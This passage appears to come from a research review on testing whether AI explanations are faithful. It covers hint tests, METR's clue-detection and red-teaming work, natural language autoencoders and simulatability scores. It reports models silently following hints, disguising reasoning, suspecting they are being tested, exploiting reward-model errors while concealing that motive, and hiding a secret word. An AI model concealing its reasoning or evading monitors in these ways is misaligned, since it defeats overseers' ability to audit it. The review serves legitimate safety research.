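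These results make a single mention rate hard to interpret. Reported rates for DeepSeek-R1 include 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%. Young's study and Anthropic's also used different prompts and versions of the model, so differences between the classifiers may not explain the whole gap. Young recommends that researchers publish the full instructions for any LLM judge, apply at least two classifiers and report the range of rates.

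The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of the answers they wrote for the user.

### Omission and incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that even when a classifier correctly finds that the reasoning omits the hint, the reasoning may only be incomplete, not unfaithful. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, and a short text has to leave most of it out. In their view, a test that requires the reasoning to mention one particular factor measures whether the model reports a known intervention, which is useful but is not the same as faithfulness.

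They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. For every model, question set and kind of hint, about 80% or more of the reasoning behind switched answers failed the test. Nearly all of it failed when the hint was metadata or a black square. They then gave three arguments that these failure rates overstate unfaithfulness.

The first is that other tests can give different results, since some of the failing reasoning passed the filler-token or unlearning test. But this was far from universal. When a metadata hint had changed Llama 3.3 70B's answers, only 1 of 659 pieces of failing reasoning passed the filler-token test. On StrategyQA, none of Gemma 3 4B's 83 failing responses to the professor's hint passed either test.

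Where the tests do disagree, they need not conflict, because the filler test concerns causal faithfulness and the hint test explanatory faithfulness.

The second argument uses repeated sampling. If the model's reasoning is merely selective, Zaman and Srivastava suggest, some other sample of it should mention the hint. They generated 128 responses per question and computed

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

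where $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint, and the average is over questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ all omit the hint, so the score is the chance that at least one mentions it. For the professor's hint, Gemma's score approached 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other small models stayed below 0.5, and with metadata and black squares the scores hardly rose.

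The chance of finding at least one mention cannot fall as the number of samples grows, so a rising score alone is not evidence of incompleteness. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, the score rises from 10% for one sample to 84% for 16, but a user who reads one response still has only a 10% chance of seeing the mention.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking. They reply that if mentions occurred at random, the scores should grow in a similar way for every kind of hint, perhaps from different starting points. But different starting points are enough to produce very different curves. On the ARC Easy questions, Gemma mentioned the professor's hint in 17% of switches and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If every sample had those odds, 16 samples would give scores of about 95% and 7%. One curve would rise steeply and the other would look almost flat, with no difference in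 kind between the two hints. (The 17% and 0.4% come from greedy decoding, so the comparison is rough.)

The LLM judge is also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 cases by hand, only 36% of the mentions that their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and got similar results, so missed mentions do not explain the first argument's findings. False mentions matter more for faithful@$k$. The judge wrongly reported a mention in about 11% of the cases without one. If such errors were independent, then more than 80% of the time it would report at least one mention among 16 responses that contained none. The nearly flat curves show that the judge cannot make errors at that rate for every kind of hint, but false mentions may explain part of the steep curve for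 the professor's hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight length limits. Their experiment did not test this, because it varied the number of responses but not their length. Anthropic found that reasoning that omitted the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space probably does not explain those omissions.

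The third and strongest argument comes from causal mediation. As described earlier, reasoning that never mentions the professor can still make the professor's answer more likely when the model reads it without the hint, partly by making the other options less likely. Such reasoning is therefore more than a justification added after the decision. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly describes the hidden information as nudging choices made along the way, producing text plausible enough that a search for logical gaps may find nothing wrong.

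Black-square hints changed the answer mostly through the reasoning, while metadata hints changed it mostly directly. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely than the model's ordinary reasoning did. The hint changed the answer despite that reasoning, so calling the explanation incomplete does not describe the problem well.

Even where mediation succeeds, it establishes only causal faithfulness. The text can still misdescribe the decision, as in the case of the job applicant's surname and some of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples. After a hint, a model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear, and other responses introduced false facts. These texts omit the hint's influence and also give reasons that the hint shaped.

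How serious an omission is depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. Suppose a model would have chosen B but chose C because of a hint. An explanation of why it switched must mention the hint, but a list of considerations in favour of C may not need to. In a hint test, the model sees only the version of the question with the hint and is not asked to compare it with the version without. Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that failing to mention the hint does not by itself prove the stated reasons false. But they do not show that an explanation of the decision is adequate if it omits the deciding cause.

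### Hints that take work to use

The standard hints state the answer outright, so a model can use them without writing anything down. METR tested whether models reveal more when using the hint takes several steps. Its researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software change record that gave the "expected answer" as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002.

To prevent lucky guesses, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A right answer was then almost certainly due to the clue. METR also measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing any reasoning. Models succeeded almost every time with the three of Anthropic's hints that METR retested, but at most 1% of the time with the hardest clues.

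METR distinguished a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge in its reasoning that it used the clue, from a relaxed one, which only requires the reasoning to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard, because the model misreports where the calculation came from, but passes the relaxed one.

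Under the relaxed standard, METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Those three may have been labelling errors. Under the strict standard, models remained unreliable on the complex clues too.

*Unspoken Hints* reports that models frequently referred to hints in the form of equations, but when the hint was just an answer, they often adopted it without saying so. The models may have mentioned the equations only because a model that has to calculate with a hint is likely to write down the calculation.

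METR then tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning if a clue was used. It gave the detector, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem and the model's output but not the clue. The detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% of clue use when models could use the clue without writing anything, even though they often didn't mention those clues. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful and still contain enough information to reveal the influence.

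The setting made detection easier in some ways. The problems were beyond the models' ability, so a right answer with no real derivation would look suspicious. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts. Professional red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would hide the use of clues. Their prompts lowered relaxed faithfulness on easy clues but not on hard ones, and the detector still caught the use of clues, partly because the disguised reasoning looked odd. METR did not train models to hide their reasoning, and it does not claim that they can't hide it.

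METR's result suggests that models' reasoning will show traces of influences that take substantial work to act on, such as a plan with several steps. It offers little reassurance about simple influences, like those studied in hint tests. METR expects that a model could take an applicant's protected characteristics into account when reading a CV without any sign of it in the reasoning.

### A fading signal

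A hint test works only if the hints change answers, and newer models follow the standard hints less often. METR already had this problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time. To get enough data, the researchers had to write an unnatural prompt that pushed models to use the hints.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published with the models in May 2025, similarly reported that Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models and in some settings "essentially not at all". The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, said that Anthropic no longer had a workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning, because its best tests relied on misbehaviour that recent models rarely showed. A month later, the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 said that the company was working on alternatives.

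These statements were too strong. Given the same six kinds of hint, later Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, still switch to wrong answers, though less often than the models of early 2025. They follow hints more readily when the hinted answer is right. The kind of hint also matters more than it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never follows a user's stated opinion, but it is much more likely to follow a leaked marking function. Anyone who tested it only with stated opinions, such as the professor's, would wrongly conclude that it no longer responds to hints.

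With fewer switches, the mention rate is calculated from a smaller and possibly unusual set of cases. METR points out that a model might follow hints mainly when it can use them without writing anything down, which is when it is least likely to mention them. Harder questions would produce more switches. Another problem is that many recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's and Google's current models, show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, outside researchers cannot tell whether the full reasoning did.

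## Whether the explanation lets an observer predict the model

A hint test reveals little about a model that ignores the hints. Both fields also judge explanations by simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the network will do on other inputs. This standard does not depend on misleading the model. The observer may be a person, but in most recent studies it is another language model. Interpretability researchers usually have the observer predict activations, while researchers who study self-explanations have it predict the model's answers.

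### Predicting a neuron from its description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 first described what a neuron responds to. Then, given only that description, it predicted the neuron's activation at each point in new texts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

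Suppose a neuron's activation on the text "The old dog chased a cat" is 9 at "dog", 6 at "cat" and 0 elsewhere. If the description is "dogs", GPT-4 might predict 10 at "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the description's score, is 0.80 even though the description misses cats. Only about 1,000 of the real neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

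Bills and colleagues acknowledged that many neurons responded to a mixture of unrelated things and that scores were lower for larger models. They also acknowledged that the descriptions were only correlational, covering when a neuron is active but not how its activity affects the output. A description could therefore score perfectly even if the neuron had no effect on the rest of the network.

Other scores are less demanding or measure something different, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts several of them in one framework. One is the share of a neuron's most strongly activating inputs that contain the described concept. If a neuron responds only to dogs and the description is "animals", this score is perfect, because inputs with weaker activations don't count. Another score divides the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron is active by the number where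 at least one of these is true. If the same neuron is active on 10 texts about dogs and the collection has 50 texts about animals, this score is 10/50, or 0.2.

Researchers now apply the same methods to sparse autoencoder features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses four scores, including the original correlation, with Gemini Flash making the predictions. It finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores, so published scores are hard to compare unless they come from the same pipeline.

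An observer may be able to score well without the description. In a test called fuzzing, the observer sees short texts with some words marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) re-examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. A simple rule that used the centre of each text but not the description beat the displayed score in 735 runs and did worse in 89. Software often cuts these texts so that the feature's strongest response falls in a predictable place. A score therefore needs a baseline that shows how well an observer could do without the description.

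### Rebuilding an activation from words

A natural language autoencoder applies the idea of prediction to a whole activation: one copy of the model describes it, and another rebuilds it from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure its success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation over many texts. The FVE is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 2 and the reconstruction gives 0.6, the FVE is 0.7.

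In the first stage of training, Claude reads many pieces of text and guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. Both copies learn from these guesses, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, but doesn't require them to be true or readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French to check whether the two copies were using a private code. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the second copy seems to rely mostly on the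 ordinary meaning of the words.

A model that read the original text could probably have done well on the same five tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model holds but cannot report. They had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. The descriptions therefore revealed knowledge that ordinary questions did not.

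### Good reconstructions from false statements

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can pass this test. Similarly, someone who hears "the largest fish in the sea" may correctly think of the blue whale, although a whale is not a fish.

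*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from statements that Claude had made false on purpose. Claude then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions fitted the text.

| | Began with ordinary guesses | Began with false statements |
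|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but it didn't make the second autoencoder truthful, and it made the first one less truthful. It did remove useless text. When the researchers had Claude end every guess with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The reward eliminates words that don't help rebuild the activation, but a false claim that varies with the text in a regular way can help.

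A few true details may also account for most of a high FVE. Even the deliberately false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, in Bazzani and Mossing's work with Qwen3-8B, a reconstructor that was given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and no description, reached 0.64. A high FVE is therefore possible without any statement about what the model is thinking.

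The experiment with false statements used a small model and little training data, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of those about a named entity and 24% of those about a detail. But its FVE is lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and that deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second pattern is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important conclusions by other methods.

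Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final training stage in which an LLM judge rewarded true claims. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check claims about the text and what might come next, but it was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which auditors most want to rely on. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reward. Their method models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and it slowed the growth of false claims during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

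Longer training also has mixed effects. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, all scores rose sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model might have solved a maths problem, although reconstruction kept improving. Another test measured whether a description could reveal that a black-square hint had caused an error. Scores on it stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

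### Hidden suspicions and hidden motives

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, partly to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in the autoencoders' descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who agreed to share them.

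Nobody can observe a model's suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Signs of suspicion became more common when they added a pattern associated with being tested to the model's activations, and less common when they subtracted it. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. This is good evidence that the measure tracks suspicion, but the percentages cannot be taken literally. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text, perhaps because the researchers read only 50 tokens of each long response.

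In another experiment, a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and applied the difference to the model, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. After this edit, odd answers became more common. The edit did not mention any number, so the description had probably captured a belief that influenced the choice.

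The most demanding test was an auditing game, in which an AI agent investigates a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This made it behave oddly in many ways, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The agent won if it discovered the common cause of these behaviours. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

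The autoencoder had an advantage because it began as a copy of the flawed model, which had already been through the same training. The choice of layer also mattered, and versions that read a later layer did not mention reward models. But these conditions are realistic for a developer auditing its own model. Researchers outside Anthropic have had some success too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models by describing how each model's activations differed from those of its original.

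### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed simulatability as a standard for machine learning in 2017. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes how researchers applied it to language models. In 2020, they tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and then automated the test by replacing the people with another model.

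*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested whether explanations from models such as GPT-4 let a reader predict the models' answers to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model's answers match such expectations. Precision was low and did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed, so training models to write explanations that people like would not necessarily make the explanations more precise.

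An observer might have predicted the answer about penguins correctly without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation adds. The score behind their estimate of the effect of randomness is called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where the two accuracies are the observer's with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30: the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 50% to 65% gives the same score. When the observer is already right 98% of the time, a single percentage point is worth 0.50, so small fluctuations have large effects.

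The questions came from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. In one dataset, the model reads a short patient profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The observer then predicts the model's decision about a second patient, whose profile differs in one or two features. Both profiles come from real data, so the second patient is a realistic case. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs of questions and averaged the results over five observers.

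Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5%. The smallest models had the least helpful explanations, but among proprietary models helpfulness showed no clear trend with size. The result held when the observers read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

Some explanations made the observers' predictions worse. For 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Its explanation had not mentioned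 gender, so an observer who believed it would have expected the car to continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to a task. When models predicted income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age, so social bias does not explain most of the misleading cases.

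### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

An explanation might help an observer predict the model only because it contains sensible thoughts about the question, which another model could have supplied. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
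|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it better than another model's explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But the last column, calculated from their figures, shows that about nine tenths of the gain from explanations doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The observers apparently learned mostly how a capable model would justify the answer.

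The remaining advantage has several possible sources. A reasoning model can consult its own chain of thought when it explains an answer, but this cannot account for the advantage in Gemma 3, which does not use a chain of thought. The model may have some access to its internal computation. In a summary of the study, Mayne and colleagues also suggest a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own habits during training.

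Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. The observer saw one question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. Chains of thought raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points.

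These results show which explanations help the observer, but not which are most faithful. A chain of thought can help by solving part of the next question. In one example, it included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, so the observer could predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. Chains of thought also helped the observer predict models that had not written them. Those written by Llama 3 8B raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models.

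### Correct predictions from the wrong explanation

An observer can predict a model correctly even when the explanation misdescribes how the model works, as with the two programs that add up the same numbers in different ways. The explanation can also cite the wrong feature. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from a patient's weight, but its explanation cites blood pressure. If the two usually rise and fall together in the test cases, an observer who relies on the explanation will still predict many of the model's outputs correctly. Only pairs of patients who differ in one but not the other would reveal the mistake.

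An accurate explanation can also fail to let an observer predict the model's other answers. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what weight the model would give for the bill. A wrong guess would not show that the explanation was inaccurate.

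The choice of follow-up questions strongly affects the score. In Mayne and colleagues' data, average NSG ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. The choice of observer matters too, since a stronger observer might learn more from an explanation or need it less. A score such as 36.5% describes a model's explanations for particular questions and observers, so it is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute measure of faithfulness.

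The tasks were also narrow. Nearly all the questions described a person by a fixed list of features and had two possible answers, which makes it easy to identify similar cases and mark predictions right or wrong. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to news summaries and medical suggestions, but Mayne and colleagues still regard free text as an open problem for their measure.

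### Predicting behaviour found in real conversations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected more varied cases. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to real users for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, claiming that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. CHIVE traced the error to the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

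These experiments served as a test of interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour of the model under study. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. In some conditions, Claude could also read that model's activations with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

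None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools. The predictor did take the tools' output into account. In the example with the renamed inputs, the autoencoder's description mentioned a random number "between min and max", which helped. But other descriptions missed the relevant information or were misleading. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but they stated that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

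This result is compatible with that of Anthropic's auditing game. In the game, the agent had to discover a planted motive that the model had learned to conceal, so a tool that named the motive was valuable. In CHIVE, the predictor had to judge how the model would behave if the prompt were different, and the behaviour in question was often a simple mistake. Karvonen and colleagues point out that audits often concern more sophisticated behaviour and claims about what a model believed. Such claims still tend to imply a cause. If auditors report that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought the bypass was legitimate, readers will assume it would not have done so otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

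### Training models to be predictable

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data, teaching models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases and also became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training contained no hints. The improvement did not seem to come from self-knowledge, since Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same records of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen did. The result was the same when the two models swapped roles.

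Hase and Potts trained a model's chain of thought to help an observer predict the model's answers. They showed the model a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and had an observer read the reasoning and predict what the model would answer if the cue were removed. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then made the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. The method discourages the model from concealing a cue's influence, but not from following the cue.

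The observer's score is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where recall is the share of influenced answers it detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. An observer that never reports an influence scores 0. Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On the logical inference problems, one of the four sets, recall rose from 12% to 87% with fewer than 3% false alarms.

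In one question, someone had eaten their husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that this was not wrong. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons of its own. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. A reader can predict from the new reasoning that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

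The gains were much smaller, about 2 points of accuracy, when the follow-up questions were about the topic itself and did not involve a cue. On two of the four question sets, an observer that never saw the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become more consistent. A model can therefore do better on a prediction test by giving more consistent answers, without explaining itself any better.

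Training on cues didn't improve the results on these general questions. It also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the observer's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

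## Testing the tests against known answers

The tests described so far often disagree, so they need testing too. Ideally, researchers would take outputs whose causes they already know and check which explanations each test scores highly. Nobody can look up the true cause of an ordinary language model's output, so researchers use substitutes, each of which can validate only part of what a test is supposed to measure.

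| Substitute for the true cause | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A network built or trained to contain a known circuit | Whether a method finds that circuit | Whether the method works on ordinary networks |
| A random network or explanation | Whether a score depends on what the network learned | Whether an explanation with a high score is correct |
| Human labels on written reasoning | Whether a detector agrees with careful readers | Whether the readers are right about the computation |
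| A fact edited into a model | Whether a measure scores an explanation citing that fact above one citing another | Whether it notices omissions in a model's own reasoning |
| Resampling the rest of the reasoning | How much a step changed the chance of the final answer | Whether the step describes the computation |

### Networks that contain a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented software that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its programs, the one Miller and colleagues used, outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each position with 1 if its character is "x" and 0 otherwise, and the next attention layer averages the marks up to each position. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Researchers can compare any proposed circuit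 with this program, but Miller and colleagues showed that the right answer still depends on the kind of ablation.

Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own direction. Trained networks look very different, so a method tuned on compiled ones might fail on them. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers, trained to follow known programs. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary and John task.

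To train such a network, Gupta and colleagues assign an attention head or MLP to each part of the program. They then make the same interchange intervention in the program and the network, and adjust the weights until the outputs match. But the outputs can match even when the network does more than the program. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, the assigned part of the network computes it correctly, and two unassigned parts contribute $x$ and $-x$. These contributions cancel, so the outputs always match. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned parts and penalise any change in the output.

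In a comparison of five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks, ACDC, which removes connections whose absence hardly changes the output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison had been much less conclusive. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version that averages gradients over several steps was competitive with ACDC.

These networks are far from ordinary language models. Each does a single small task, so it has too few features to show superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The training also guarantees the circuit only for swaps between inputs from that task, so an unassigned part can still add a constant to the output, which zero ablation would remove.

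### Random networks and random explanations

An easier test compares a method's explanations in two cases where they should differ, so researchers don't need to know the correct explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this test on methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. If a method produces the same highlights after researchers randomise the network's weights, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. The gradient explanation of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, by contrast, is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do.

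In one test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Given a handwritten zero, most methods highlighted very similar areas for a properly trained network and one trained on random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, among the methods that did not depend on the network's parameters.

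However, the result depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different result for the random one. An image of a single digit contains little else to highlight, so similar maps may result from the image as much as from the method.

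Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of features from trained models. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps failed a similar check because they aligned algorithms with untrained networks.

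In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at random. In another, the direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using features to edit one fact about a city without changing others.

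The closest matches mostly came from the version whose directions could move, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction chosen by training, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the random directions were fully fixed, the reconstruction captured 0.58 of the variation, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained autoencoder, and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. Yet these fixed directions identified concepts as well as trained ones did. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

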